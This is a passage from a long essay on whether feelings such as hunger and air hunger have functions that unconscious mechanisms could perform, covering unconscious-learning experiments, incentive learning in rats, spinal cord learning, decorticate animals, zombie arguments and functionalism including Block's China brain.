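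This seemed to show that the brain could learn a cue's value without the person seeing the cue. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found such learning, but only when people were attending to the place where the hidden cue appeared.

Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) then repeated the original experiment in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, a registered replication, meaning that they committed to a plan in advance. They found no learning. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry for *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, lists the attempt as failed and quotes the paper's conclusion that there was evidence for the absence of unconscious learning.

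Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether 38 participants could learn to tell winning symbols from losing ones when the symbols were hidden. They excluded trials on which someone correctly identified a feature of the hidden symbol with any confidence, and left out people who did so often. The average learning score was 2.90 when the symbols were visible and 0.03 when they were hidden, where 0 means that someone can't tell the two kinds apart. Participants who had learned with visible symbols also fell to chance once the symbols were hidden.

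Hidden symbols may trigger a response only if it has become a habit. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) tested this in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*. They gave participants 400 trials of practice at taking or passing up ice creams according to the symbol on the screen, then changed which ice creams were worth taking. If participants were acting from habit, they would do better with symbols that still called for the practised response.

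The 75 participants in the final analysis showed this pattern with visible symbols. They were right 86% of the time when they should still take the ice cream, but only 54% of the time when they should now take one they had practised passing up. With hidden symbols the figures were 46% and 44%, so there was no sign of the habit.

Skora and colleagues take their results to support the idea that flexible behaviour requires consciousness. But they also raise the possibility that the mask used to keep a symbol out of awareness may weaken the signal so much that it never reaches the parts of the brain that store the symbol's value. That would explain why both the experience and the response were missing. Block's warning about blindsight also applies here.

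The result for habits makes this explanation more plausible. Solms, like many others, thinks that habits run without feeling. But a driver who changes gear out of habit can see the road clearly, whereas a masked cue appears only briefly. Hiding a cue from someone is therefore a poor way to reproduce the conditions in which they respond to it automatically.

Researchers also disagree about whether even simpler learning can happen without awareness. If a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, people start to blink at the tone. Some researchers think people can learn this without noticing the connection, at least if the tone and the puff overlap. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports evidence from two experiments that people do need to notice it.

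Pessiglione and colleagues hid the symbols from players but showed them on screen when they had won or lost a pound, which presumably pleased or annoyed them. So even a successful replication would have left open whether the feeling of winning taught them.

### Rats that have to taste the food

The best experimental evidence that a felt reaction has a function comes from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine's work on *incentive learning*. In the basic experiment, rats that aren't hungry learn to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. The experimenters then make the rats hungry and let them press the lever again, but deliver no food, so the rats have to rely on memory.

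Rats that learned to press a lever for food when they weren't hungry don't press harder as soon as they become hungry, even though they need food and know how to get it. They press harder only if they have had a chance to eat that food while hungry, away from the lever. Likewise, rats that learned to press while hungry keep pressing when they are full, unless they have already eaten the food on a full stomach.

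So besides having the need, the rat apparently has to find out how good the food is to it in its new state. Dickinson illustrates the idea with a holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. He later went looking for more watermelon, and had to taste it to discover that he no longer liked it.

Another experiment by Balleine, Dickinson and a colleague, published in 1995, shows that the reaction at the moment of tasting matters. Rats learned two actions that earned two different rewards, and an injection then made them ill. Afterwards they tasted both rewards again, one of them after a dose of ondansetron, a drug that reduces nausea. In the final test they worked more for the reward they had tasted under the drug. The difference was in how their bodies reacted to the taste, since their knowledge of the levers hadn't changed and the illness was the same for both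 rewards.

Balleine and Dickinson propose that feeling connects two systems that otherwise couldn't communicate. One tracks the body's needs, and the other, the planning system, represents which actions lead to which results. The planning system has no direct access to hunger, but it can detect that the food was delicious. This matches the fifth job closely, and part of the fourth, because the rat later uses what it learned to decide how hard to work.

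But an unfelt signal would explain the results just as well. For example, a circuit in an animal's brain might store a value of 2 for a food the animal has eaten only when full. When the animal becomes hungry, the value stays at 2, because the circuit changes it only when food is in the mouth. If the hungry animal then tastes the food, its taste sensor sends a signal of 8. The circuit moves the value halfway towards the signal, to 5, and from then on the animal works harder for the food.

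The same rule reproduces the ondansetron result. Suppose both rewards have a stored value of 8 before the illness. Tasting one afterwards produces a signal of −6, which lowers its value to 1. The drug weakens the signal for the other to −1, so its value falls only to 3.5, and the circuit prefers this second reward. The circuit must keep needs and plans in separate places and connect them through tasting, but the calculation works whether or not the signal feels like anything.

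Animals also don't always need to taste something to revalue it. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, one of the researchers in the drinking study, taught rats to associate a lever with an unpleasantly salty solution, and the rats turned away from the lever. When the researchers made them short of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats immediately approached the lever and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in that state. They were reacting to a cue, not performing a learned action like pressing for food, so the result doesn't contradict Dickinson and Balleine. But it shows that a need can change what a rat finds attractive without any new experience of pleasure.

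Incentive learning is therefore good evidence that an evaluative reaction has some effects that the need alone doesn't have. If the reaction *is* the feeling, then feeling has those effects. The experiments can't show whether it is, because a rat can't report whether it feels anything.

### A spinal cord that learns

In experiments published in 1998, Grau and colleagues studied learning in a much smaller part of the nervous system. They cut the spinal cords of rats high in the back, so that the brain could neither receive signals from the hind legs nor control them. They arranged a wire so that its tip touched salt water whenever one leg hung down, which completed a circuit and shocked the leg. Lifting the leg stopped the shock.

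Over about half an hour, the rats held the leg up for longer and longer. To check that the shocks weren't just making the muscles contract, Grau and colleagues gave each rat a partner that received the same shocks at the same times, wherever its own leg was. The partners didn't learn to hold up their legs, even later, when they could have avoided the shocks. The separated cord was therefore sensitive to the connection between leg position and shock.

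This is a simple version of the fifth job. The spinal cord registers something harmful and changes its behaviour according to the result. It deals with one kind of input and one movement, so it doesn't have to rank needs or explore a new situation.

People with completely severed spinal cords say that they feel nothing when a leg jerks away from a pinprick, and most people would say that no feeling is involved. But the reports come from the brain, which no longer receives anything from that part of the cord, so these people cannot tell whether anything below the injury feels the pinprick.

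Physiologists argued about this in the nineteenth century. In 1853 Eduard Pflüger put acid on the skin of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with the nearer foot. When he cut off that foot, the frog eventually used the other one. He concluded that the spinal cord had some consciousness. Hermann Lotze thought the cord was only repeating habits the frog had acquired while its brain was intact. Grau's rats make Lotze's answer less convincing, because their cords learned something new after the cut. They give little support to Pflüger's conclusion, because a simple circuit can learn in the same way.

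Solms can hardly agree with Pflüger that the spinal cord feels, because he places feeling in the upper brainstem, and the cord below the cut is cut off from it. His theory therefore implies that a piece of nervous tissue can learn from results without feeling anything. Anyone who thinks that all such learning requires feeling has to accept that the cord feels. It is easier to believe that the simplest learning doesn't require feeling.

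### Emotional behaviour without a cortex

An animal that loses its cortex but keeps its brainstem is much livelier. In the late nineteenth century, Friedrich Goltz kept a dog alive for many months after removing most of its cortex. It walked about, slept and woke, growled when handled and refused meat made bitter with quinine. In the 1920s, Walter Cannon and Sydney Britton found that the slightest provocation made cats without a cortex arch their backs, lash their tails and claw. They called this "sham rage" because they assumed the cats felt no anger.

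The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp drew nearly the opposite conclusion from rats. He thought that rats without a cortex had real emotional feelings. Young rats that have lost their cortex soon after birth still play and wrestle with one another. When Panksepp asked 16 students to watch a normal rat and one without a cortex and say which was which, 12 got it wrong.

The same question arises for children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of their cerebral hemispheres missing and fluid filling the space. Solms relies on a long description by Merker, who read more than 26,000 messages from an internet group for parents and carers. In 2004, Merker also spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video.

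Merker reports that the children smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and cried or arched their backs when they weren't. They preferred familiar people and particular toys or tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on favourite toys, apparently because they had learned what would happen. Several also had absence seizures, brief lapses in which they stopped responding. Merker thinks these lapses are strong evidence that the children are conscious the rest of the time, because it is unclear what they could be lapsing from if they weren't. Alan Shewmon and colleagues had earlier examined four children with the condition and judged all of them conscious.

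Solms and Merker think the children show that feeling doesn't require a cortex. The children respond in ways that we would take as signs of feeling in any other child, and a brain scan is no obvious reason to interpret those responses differently. Solms adds that if the cortex produced consciousness, removing it should abolish consciousness.

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear, argues that circuits below the cortex detect threats and produce defensive behaviour, but that conscious feelings of fear depend on the cortex. On that view, brainstem circuits could make a child without a cortex smile or cry with no experience of joy or distress, and a lapse in responding would not show a loss of experience. Sceptics can also point out that some cortical tissue usually survives in hydranencephaly, and that loving parents may see more in a smile than a stranger would.

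The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a sign of feeling. Solms treats emotional behaviour as good evidence even without a report. Someone who relies mainly on reports will find nothing here that requires feeling, but cannot rule it out either. The children's lack of reports is a poor reason to conclude that they feel nothing.

More drastic operations show that an animal's emotional reactions don't reliably show what it can do with them. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren described rats whose brains they had cut just above the midbrain. The rats never looked for food, so the researchers had to feed them by tube. But they swallowed sweet solutions placed in their mouths, rejected bitter ones, and accepted more when they were hungry than when they were full. Unlike normal rats, they didn't learn to avoid a taste that had come before an illness.

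These rats reacted to tastes according to their bodily needs but apparently couldn't learn from the reaction as Dickinson and Balleine's rats did. If they didn't feel the reaction, a brain can evaluate food without feeling. If they did feel it, that kind of learning must also need something else, which the missing parts of the brain provide.

### How strong the evidence is

The ratings below concern whether brains do each job without awareness, and they take into account the doubts about measurement.

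| Job | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a need | People in deep sleep breathe harder as carbon dioxide rises | Strong |
| Telling needs apart | GY and the masked-number experiments, but these concern things people see; Grill and Norgren's rats distinguish tastes, and may or may not feel them | Moderate for hidden stimuli, weak for needs |
| Ranking needs | No direct test; thirst changed the effect of hidden faces in Winkielman and colleagues' study, but the thirst was felt | Very weak |
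| Guiding choice in new situations | TN and Helen avoided obstacles, but may have had some visual experience; GY couldn't use what he detected to follow a new rule | Weak |
| Learning from the result | Spinal cords learn to hold up a leg; learning from hidden symbols failed to replicate | Fairly strong for one simple movement, if the cord feels nothing; weak for choosing between actions |

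## What zombie arguments show about the circuit

Someone could record every nerve impulse in Grill and Norgren's rats and still wonder whether the rats felt anything. Zombie arguments generalise this doubt to the claim that no collection of physical facts guarantees experience. If true, the claim applies to the woman in the burning building as much as to the wheeled machine.

### The argument

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, uses P for the complete truth about the universe at the level of microphysics, and Q for some truth about experience. P therefore covers every particle in the woman's lungs, blood and brain, and Q could be the fact that she feels starved of air. The argument has four steps:

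1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.
4. Therefore materialism is false.

Materialism, or physicalism, is the view that the physical facts determine all other facts, including those about experience. "Possible" here means that things could have been that way, even if the laws of nature would have had to be different, as when we say that pigs could have flown.

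Most of the dispute is about steps 1 and 2. Chalmers supports step 3 with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If a world could match ours physically but differ in experience, God would have had more work to do after settling all the physical facts. *Describing zombies* quotes an earlier version of the argument from Chalmers's 1996 book, which starts with the premise that our world contains conscious experiences. Anyone who denies this premise can reject the argument at once, but few people deny it.

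Chalmers calls something conceivable if even perfect reasoning could not rule it out. He needs this strict standard because people can conceive of impossible things if they don't think hard enough. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who has seen neither a proof nor a counterexample can conceive of it being true and of it being false, but only one of these is possible.

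The zombie argument works the same way for hunger as for seeing red, because Q can be any truth about experience. This counts against Solms's suspicion that nobody would have worried about conceivability if philosophers had started with feelings such as hunger instead of perception and thought.

Starting with feelings may still matter to a related argument. Chalmers points out that step 1 needs only a physical duplicate whose experiences differ slightly from the original's, not a creature with no experience. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, a reply to critics, he reports that Sydney Shoemaker denies that zombies are conceivable but accepts that people with inverted colour experiences are.

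It is much harder to conceive of a physical duplicate of the woman that gasps, turns back and screams for help while finding suffocation delightful. But like Solms and colleagues' argument about exchanging pleasure for pain, this difficulty doesn't rule out a duplicate that feels nothing.

### Can anyone conceive of the duplicate?

Dennett argues that people who claim to imagine a zombie never imagine one in full. Besides walking downstairs, the woman's duplicate must focus more narrowly as the air gets worse, compare the staircase with the corridor, wonder whether it is panicking, and wake at night months later thinking about smoke. Someone who pictures a sleepwalker or a robot has left out most of this.

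Dennett compares removing consciousness from such a creature to removing a person's health while leaving all their bodily functions and powers intact. Once the heart, lungs and stamina are all in order, there is no health left to remove.

This is a good reason to distrust a quick intuition about zombies. But the comparison with health works only if experience consists of functions, as health does, and Chalmers denies this. People who have imagined the duplicate in great detail often say they still don't see a contradiction.

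According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk was among the philosophers who argued in the 1970s that zombies were possible. He later changed his mind. In *Zapping the Zombies*, he grants that the idea at least seems to make sense, and in *Zombies and Consciousness*, he tries to show that it doesn't actually make sense.

Kirk first argues that if a zombie's body can do everything by physical means alone, then our experiences must be something extra that physical processes produce but that has no effect on them. He asks us to imagine that activity in a zombie's visual system also makes tiny moving pictures appear on the soles of its feet. The pictures affect nothing else, so the zombie cannot notice, compare or remember them, and they don't enable it to see.

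If our experiences had no effects, we would be just as unable to notice them, compare them or think about them, yet we do all three. Kirk concludes that the story contradicts itself and that zombies are therefore not conceivable.

Sepetyi, in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, disputes the argument. One way to resist it is to deny that noticing an experience is a purely physical process. If noticing a pain partly consists in having it, the pain doesn't need to send a signal to the brain before the person can notice it. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that zombies not only have no feelings but also can't notice or think about feelings as we do.

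In *The Conceivability of Shombies*, Richard Brown is willing to grant step 2 but still finds the argument inconclusive. A shombie is a physical duplicate of a person that has experiences and no non-physical properties. Chalmers can conceive of a world with exactly our physics and nothing added as lacking experience, and a physicalist can conceive of the same world as having it. If both are ideally conceivable, step 2 implies that both are possible. But the same world can't both contain experience and lack it, so at least one side must be wrong about what is ideally conceivable.

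Nobody can reason perfectly, so the main evidence for step 1 is that many people who have thought hard about zombies have found no contradiction. That is some evidence, but people have also thought hard about false mathematical conjectures without finding the mistake.

### From conceivable to possible

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Their usual example is water. In 1700 nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that water is H₂O, and someone could have conceived of it as something else without contradicting themselves. But water is H₂O, and most philosophers conclude that it couldn't have been anything else, because a liquid with a different composition wouldn't have been water, however much it looked like it.

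The philosopher David Papineau imagines a historian who has a complete physical description of everyone in ancient Rome, including their hair colour, but doesn't know which of them is Tully (Cicero). The historian can't deduce that Tully had brown hair, yet nobody would conclude that Tully's hair was non-physical. Papineau thinks that people can similarly have the concept of pain without knowing which physical state it refers to, so zombies are conceivable even though they are impossible.

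Chalmers replies that someone who conceives of water without H₂O is conceiving of something possible but misdescribing it. They are imagining a world where a different liquid, which philosophers call XYZ, fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. Such a world could have existed, although strictly speaking it would have contained no water.

He doesn't think the physicalist can redescribe the zombie world in this way. Although a liquid can look and taste like water without being water, any state that feels like pain is pain, and a world in which nothing feels like pain contains no pain.

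Chalmers recognises one gap in this reasoning. The world we conceive of might contain something that behaves exactly like mass but has a different underlying nature. If the underlying nature of mass helps give rise to experience, that world could lack experience without being a true physical duplicate of ours.

This reply explains the water case well, but it doesn't show that every coherent description corresponds to some possible world. Papineau can say that zombies are an exception, and Chalmers can ask why there should be an exception just where physicalists need one. Zinbiel, a blogger who thinks zombies are impossible, accepts that those who agree with him need to explain where the imagination goes wrong.

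Nagel (1998), in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, says we don't need research to know that the number 379 has no parents, because the concept of a number excludes it. But before people learned that sound consists of waves, the idea that a sound has microscopic parts would have seemed almost as strange. They had no clear idea what it could mean, and they might easily have mistaken their confusion for proof that it was false.

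Nagel thinks we are in a similar position with the mind. He believes that mental and physical states are necessarily connected, and that it only seems possible for a normal, working human body to be a zombie because our concepts are too limited. He hopes people will one day look at a brain and understand that they are seeing what tasting chocolate looks like from outside. But he doesn't claim to have the concepts this would require, and he says we shouldn't believe an experience is a brain state unless we can understand how it could be.

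The zombie argument leaves physicalists to explain why nobody can derive the woman's air hunger from a description of her brain. It proves physicalism false only if step 2 is true, and the examples philosophers use to test step 2 don't settle whether it holds for experience.

### Why the circuit isn't a zombie

A drink can be hot, brown and bitter without caffeine, but an exact physical duplicate of a cup of caffeinated coffee contains caffeine. The existence of decaffeinated coffee is therefore not evidence that caffeine is non-physical.

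The categorising circuit differs from a zombie, which would be a physical duplicate of the woman without her feelings. The circuit does some of the jobs that feeling seems to do in her, but it doesn't have her brainstem, blood or nerve cells. A physicalist who thinks air hunger is a brain process has no reason to expect it in a small program that stores two numbers. Many physicalists can therefore accept that an unconscious circuit could sort and rank needs, and engineers may already have built one.

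| Creature without feeling | What it shares with the woman | What follows if it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Every physical detail | Physicalism is false |
| Functional equivalent | The detailed causal organisation of her brain | That organisation doesn't guarantee feeling, but physicalism may still be true |
| Substitute | Some or all of the jobs her feeling does | Those jobs don't require feeling |

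Philosophers often blur these differences by using the word "zombie" loosely. In an exchange with Dennett, Galen Strawson quotes Dennett's definition of a zombie as a creature that behaves just like a normal human being but isn't conscious. Strawson points out that this could be a brilliant machine with a flesh-like covering. Such a machine would be a substitute, and so are the two "zombies" that Solms and colleagues imagine in the drug test.

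According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes thought that a human body that suddenly lost its mind might go on breathing, and might even walk or sing mindlessly, but couldn't behave in characteristically human ways. He therefore accepted that something unconscious could produce simple behaviour, but not that it could behave exactly like a conscious person, as a zombie would. Descartes was a dualist, so people can reject physicalism and still doubt that a body without feeling could, for example, escape a burning building.

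A successful argument against zombies wouldn't show that the circuit feels anything, either. If Kirk is right that zombies are incoherent, the woman's exact duplicate must have air hunger. But that has no bearing on whether a machine with two sensors and some memory feels anything, because the machine isn't a duplicate of her.

Kirk argues against zombies, but he still needs a separate theory of which systems are conscious. He proposes that a creature has conscious perception if it has a "basic package" of capacities for perceiving and if incoming information is "directly active" in it. Roughly, this means the information affects the creature's decisions at once, without the creature having to call it up. He thinks quite simple creatures, and even suitable artefacts, could meet these conditions. Someone could accept his argument against zombies and reject this theory, or the other way round.

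The dispute over the circuit therefore doesn't depend on whether an exact duplicate of the woman could be a zombie, with no experience. A defender of the circuit needs to show only that some physical difference between it and the woman accounts for her feeling, and that the circuit can do its jobs despite that difference. An opponent has to show that anything capable of those jobs would also have whatever produces feeling.

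### Solms and the "affective zombie"

In 2019, Solms granted that non-conscious "feelings" could have done the job if evolution had found another way, and he referred to philosophical zombies in the same sentence. But a zombie has the same body as its conscious twin, whereas Solms describes a substitute that would do the job in a different way.

The comparison with legs, which Solms repeats in 2021, also concerns substitutes, in this case a snake for a walking animal. The equivalent of a zombie would be a horse whose legs moved exactly like a trotting horse's, over the same ground, but which wasn't trotting. Nobody can conceive of that, because trotting consists of moving in that way. If feeling consists of a brain process, a zombie is equally impossible, but we can't see that by examining the process, as we can by examining the horse's movement.

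According to Solms and colleagues, Nagel considers an "affective zombie" logically impossible, but they don't define the term, so it is hard to tell what kind of creature they mean. If it is just a creature with unfelt feelings, it is impossible by definition, and we learn nothing about the mechanism from that.

The term could also mean an exact physical duplicate of an animal with feelings. In 1998 Nagel already believed that a human zombie was impossible, but he thought nobody could discover the necessary connection between body and mind by reasoning alone. Calling this a "logical impossibility" is misleading, since it suggests that the idea of a zombie contradicts itself.

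It would help Solms most to read the unconscious circuit as a system that has the mechanism he describes but no experience. To see whether this is a contradiction, we can describe the mechanism without using the words "feeling" or "affect". The system has several needs and keeps them separate. It infers the state of each from unreliable signals, gives one need priority, and changes its plans as its confidence rises or falls, all without experiencing anything.

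The last sentence may be false of any such system, but it doesn't contradict the others. It would do so only if we added that the system *feels* its most urgent need. So on this reading, the logical impossibility comes from describing the system as one that feels, not from its mechanism.

Nagel's earlier views don't help Solms here either. In 1998 he wrote that our mental concepts alone don't make any purely functional description of a system entail that it is conscious. Solms and colleagues claim almost the opposite when they say that explaining the function of feeling automatically explains experience. Nagel may have changed his mind by 2021, but someone can believe that human zombies are impossible without believing that an artificial agent with the right functions must feel.

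Solms can still hold both positions, because the 2019 concession is about substitutes and the 2026 claim is about one particular mechanism. But if an unconscious substitute could perform the task, explaining the task doesn't automatically explain experience, so Solms has to explain what is special about the mechanism. He can't do that by defining it as the one that feels.

He would do better to treat the connection between mechanism and feeling as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O. He could then accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, which would fit his 2019 concession and his comparison of mind and brain with thunder and lightning. But he would have to give up the claim that we can know the connection in advance.

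He would also need evidence about what feeling is identical with. If feeling is the organisation he and his colleagues describe, an artificial agent could have it. If feeling is a chemical or electrical process in the brainstem, a program with the same organisation might have no feelings, even though no zombie is possible.

### What a zombie would say

Suppose the woman reaches the street and tells a firefighter that she felt as if she was suffocating. Her zombie duplicate would say the same, because its brain, lungs and throat would go through the same physical changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) notes that some zombies would often discuss consciousness. For example, a zombie duplicate of the philosopher David Chalmers would publish papers arguing that physics can't explain his experiences.

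It is less clear whether the duplicate would believe what it said. If a belief is a state that guides reasoning and speech, the duplicate believes that it felt starved of air and is as sincere as the woman. But if being in pain is part of believing that one is in pain, the duplicate has only an imitation of her belief.

Some philosophers suggest that the zombie duplicate's claim to have feelings might even be true, because its word "feeling" might refer to the brain state that normally makes it use the word. That seems unlikely if we imagine it arguing with another zombie who insists that nobody in their world has any experiences, since the second zombie is right by definition.

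The similarity between the woman's report and the duplicate's is a problem for anyone who thinks zombies are possible. Physical events are enough to produce the duplicate's report. The same events happen in the woman's brain, so they seem enough to produce hers, and she would apparently have said the same thing whether or not she felt anything.

Her report would then give no evidence that she feels to a listener who didn't know whether brains like hers came with feelings. If someone who feels and someone physically identical who doesn't each have a 99% chance of making the report, hearing it multiplies the odds that she feels by 99/99, or 1, which leaves them unchanged.

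A dualist who agrees with Descartes can respond that feelings affect the body, so a body without them wouldn't produce the report through its normal workings. Chalmers accepts that the zombie would say the same things, but argues that the woman knows about her air hunger because she has it, not by inferring it from what she says. This may explain how she knows, but it is still strange that her words match an experience that didn't help to cause them.

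Physicalists have a simpler answer. If the feeling is one of the events in her brain, nobody can remove it and leave all those events in place. The feeling can then help cause the report in the ordinary way, and the report is good evidence for the feeling.

A listener raised a more practical version of the problem in the talk that Solms and colleagues published in 2022. Solms had described patients who talked about their feelings despite extensive damage to the cortex, and the listener pointed out that a language model such as GPT-3 could produce similar conversations. Solms replied that the same doubt applied to everyone in the discussion, since any of them could be a zombie. He said that scientists could not solve this metaphysical problem and could only test predictions against the evidence.

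This is a sensible answer to someone who doubts the patients merely because doubt is always possible. But we can trust a patient more than a language model without first proving that zombies are impossible. The patient's words come from a human brain that has much in common with the listener's, including the regions where Solms thinks feelings arise, whereas the model's words could simply be a product of its training.

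The same applies to a categorising circuit. If the invented circuit had a speaker instead of a warning lamp, and the speaker announced "I can't breathe", the announcement would be evidence only that a number had passed 7. A circuit that described its states in its own words and reasoned about them would be harder to dismiss, but we would still need to know what caused the descriptions.

The zombie's reports also bear on why people find it so hard to believe that a mechanism could feel. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, argues that the gap between our physical and mental concepts is a poor explanation of this intuition. In his example, a historian can't deduce the colour of Tully's hair from the physical facts, but isn't tempted to find the colour mysterious.

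If the correct explanation of why people believe their feelings are more than brain activity refers only to physical processes, it applies to zombies too. A zombie would be just as convinced, although it had no feelings at all. So this conviction is weak evidence that feelings are more than brain activity. The woman's belief that she feels *something* is much harder to dismiss, because she could be wrong about what air hunger is and still be right that she had it.

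## Functionalism: whether whatever plays the role of a feeling is one

Functionalists think that anything with a state that plays the same causal role as the woman's air hunger has air hunger too, whether it is made of nerve cells or silicon.

Functionalists disagree about where to get the description of a feeling's role. *Analytic functionalists*, such as David Lewis and David Armstrong, get it from everyday understanding. Anyone who knows what "thirst" means knows roughly what makes people thirsty and what they do about it, and analytic functionalists think this is enough to define the word. *Psychofunctionalists* get the description from scientific psychology, so it can include facts that most people have never heard of.

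Either way, the definition mustn't be circular. Thirst makes people want to drink, but it would be no help to define thirst by wanting, and wanting by states like thirst. Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, explains that functionalists therefore try to replace mental terms with descriptions that contain no mental vocabulary. Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, gives a recipe for this, which he credits to Lewis. Write down a psychological theory T, then replace each mental term in it with a variable: F₁, F₂ and so on. If F₁ replaces "thirst", the definition is

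x is thirsty if and only if ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁, …, Fₙ) and x has F₁]

In words, x is thirsty if some set of states has the causes and effects that T describes, and x is in the first of those states.

### A definition of thirst

The table below contains a short everyday theory of thirst. F₁ replaces "thirst", F₂ replaces "the belief that there is water nearby", and F₃ replaces "the belief that one is thirsty". We can test the two-need circuit against this theory by supposing that the circuit tracks heat and lack of water instead of heat and lack of air.

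| Clause | What happens in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Going without water typically causes F₁ | The number for water rises |
| Signs of water typically cause F₂ | The stored probability that there is water nearby rises |
| F₁ and F₂ together typically cause x to drink, unless another need is more urgent | The circuit sends the agent to the water, unless heat is more urgent |
| Drinking typically ends F₁ | The number for water falls |
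| F₁ typically causes F₃ | A warning lamp lights, if an engineer has added one |

With the lamp, the circuit meets every clause, so by this definition it gets thirsty. That is hard to believe, and the last clause shows what has gone wrong. Without the word "belief", the clause requires only that F₁ cause some other state, and a lit lamp is another state. The theory also has to describe what beliefs do, for example:

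- If someone asks x how it is, F₃ typically causes x to answer that it is thirsty.
- F₃ combines with other beliefs to produce new ones, as when a thirsty hiker concludes that she should turn back before her water runs out.
- F₃ typically causes x to try to end F₁ itself, as when a patient who isn't allowed to drink sucks a piece of ice.

The lamp does none of this. The longer definition also creates a problem for F₂, which now has to do whatever beliefs do. Someone who believes there is water nearby can use that belief to work out how to soak a scarf, even if they aren't thirsty, but the circuit's stored probability affects only which way the agent goes.

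### All of the role, or part of it

If functionalism is true, a circuit that plays the whole role of thirst is thirsty. For an analytic functionalist, calling it an "unconscious equivalent" of a thirsty person is a contradiction. For a psychofunctionalist, an unconscious equivalent is impossible but not contradictory, like water that isn't H₂O. A circuit that plays only part of the role may feel nothing, but it doesn't do everything that thirst does.

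A functionalist can therefore accept that an unconscious circuit could do all five jobs that Solms and colleagues attribute to feeling, as long as the role of feeling includes more than those jobs. The disagreement is then about what else the role includes, which depends on how finely we describe it.

For example, a psychofunctionalist could add the result of the stomach-tube experiment to the definition of thirst, so that a thirsty creature learns from relief only if the water passes through its mouth. A robot that only checked the level in its water tank would then not count as thirsty, however well it reasoned and talked about needing water.

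Block calls a theory "liberal" if it attributes mental states to things that don't have them, and "chauvinist" if it denies them to things that do. The short definition of thirst is liberal. A definition that included every detail of the human throat and kidneys would be chauvinist, since it would imply that fish and intelligent aliens could never be thirsty.

Solms and colleagues' account is much like a psychofunctional definition of feeling. It sets conditions about separate needs, unreliable signals and priority, but none about reports or beliefs about oneself. Their agent could therefore meet them all and still fail the everyday definition of thirst. The language model Claude can talk and reason about thirst, but never goes without water. Functionalism in general doesn't settle which conditions matter, so two functionalists could agree about everything that happens inside a system and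 still disagree about whether it feels.

### A nation organised like a brain

Block attacks functionalism by describing systems that have the right organisation but don't seem to feel anything. He starts with a simple version of the theory that describes a mind by a *machine table*. For every combination of state and input, the table specifies what the system does and which state it goes into next. This is Block's table for a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

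| | Someone inserts a nickel (5 cents) | Someone inserts a dime (10 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Give nothing; go to state 2 | Give a Coke; stay in state 1 |
| State 2 | Give a Coke; go to state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

In state 2 the Coke machine has already received a nickel, so in a very crude sense it "wants" another one. Block adds that no functionalist should say that a Coke machine wants anything. Functionalists of this kind make the claim about a vastly larger table that describes a person.

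In *The China Brain*, an extract from *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) imagines a body that looks human but has a hollow head. Nerves from its sense organs switch on lights inside the head, where a group of little men press buttons that control its muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state, and each man follows one rule from a table. For example, if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

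Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China. They communicate by two-way radio and watch satellites that display the system's current state. For an hour, the nation controls the body just as a particular person's brain would. If that person would have been in pain, functionalism implies that the whole system is in pain. But it is hard to believe in a pain that none of the billion people feels.

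One objection is that the nation would work too slowly to have a mind. Block replies that we might meet intelligent creatures who seemed almost motionless until we watched a sped-up film of them.

Chalmers makes a better objection, which is that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. Block had anticipated this, arguing that we know from our own case that brains can produce experience but have no such knowledge about nations. He adds that the system's screams are poor evidence of pain, because its designers built it to imitate a person, which is enough to explain the screams.

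Functionalists can still object that Block assumes what he needs to prove. Thomas Clark argues in *Function and Phenomenology* (1995) that experience may be identical to certain functions that control behaviour. If it is, nobody can stipulate that a system with those functions has no experience. Block reports that many of his critics accept that even such strange systems would have experiences.

The nation also differs from a brain because its satellites display one state at a time, which has to sum up everything about the person, while each of a brain's billions of parts has its own state. By Chalmers's definition, the nation would be functionally equivalent to a brain only if its people imitated the separate neurons, about a hundred each. A functionalist who thinks this difference matters can deny that the nation as first described feels pain without giving up functionalism.

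Block later conceded that a body run in this way seems to lack thoughts as much as feelings. The example may therefore show only that people find it hard to attribute any kind of mind to a crowd.

### Could we know that we feel?

Shoemaker argues that no state could play the whole role of pain without feeling like something. Part of pain's role is to make people believe they are in a state that feels a certain way. An unfelt state with the same role would produce the same belief, so someone in that state would be sure that it hurt, and neither their behaviour nor introspection would reveal the mistake. Shoemaker asks what would then justify any of us in assuming that our own pains were felt.

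Block sets out the argument in four steps, which come to this:

1. If an unfelt state could play the role of pain, the felt quality of pain makes no difference to what pain does.
2. If it makes no difference to what pain does, we can't know about it.
3. We do know about it.
4. Therefore no unfelt state could play the role of pain.

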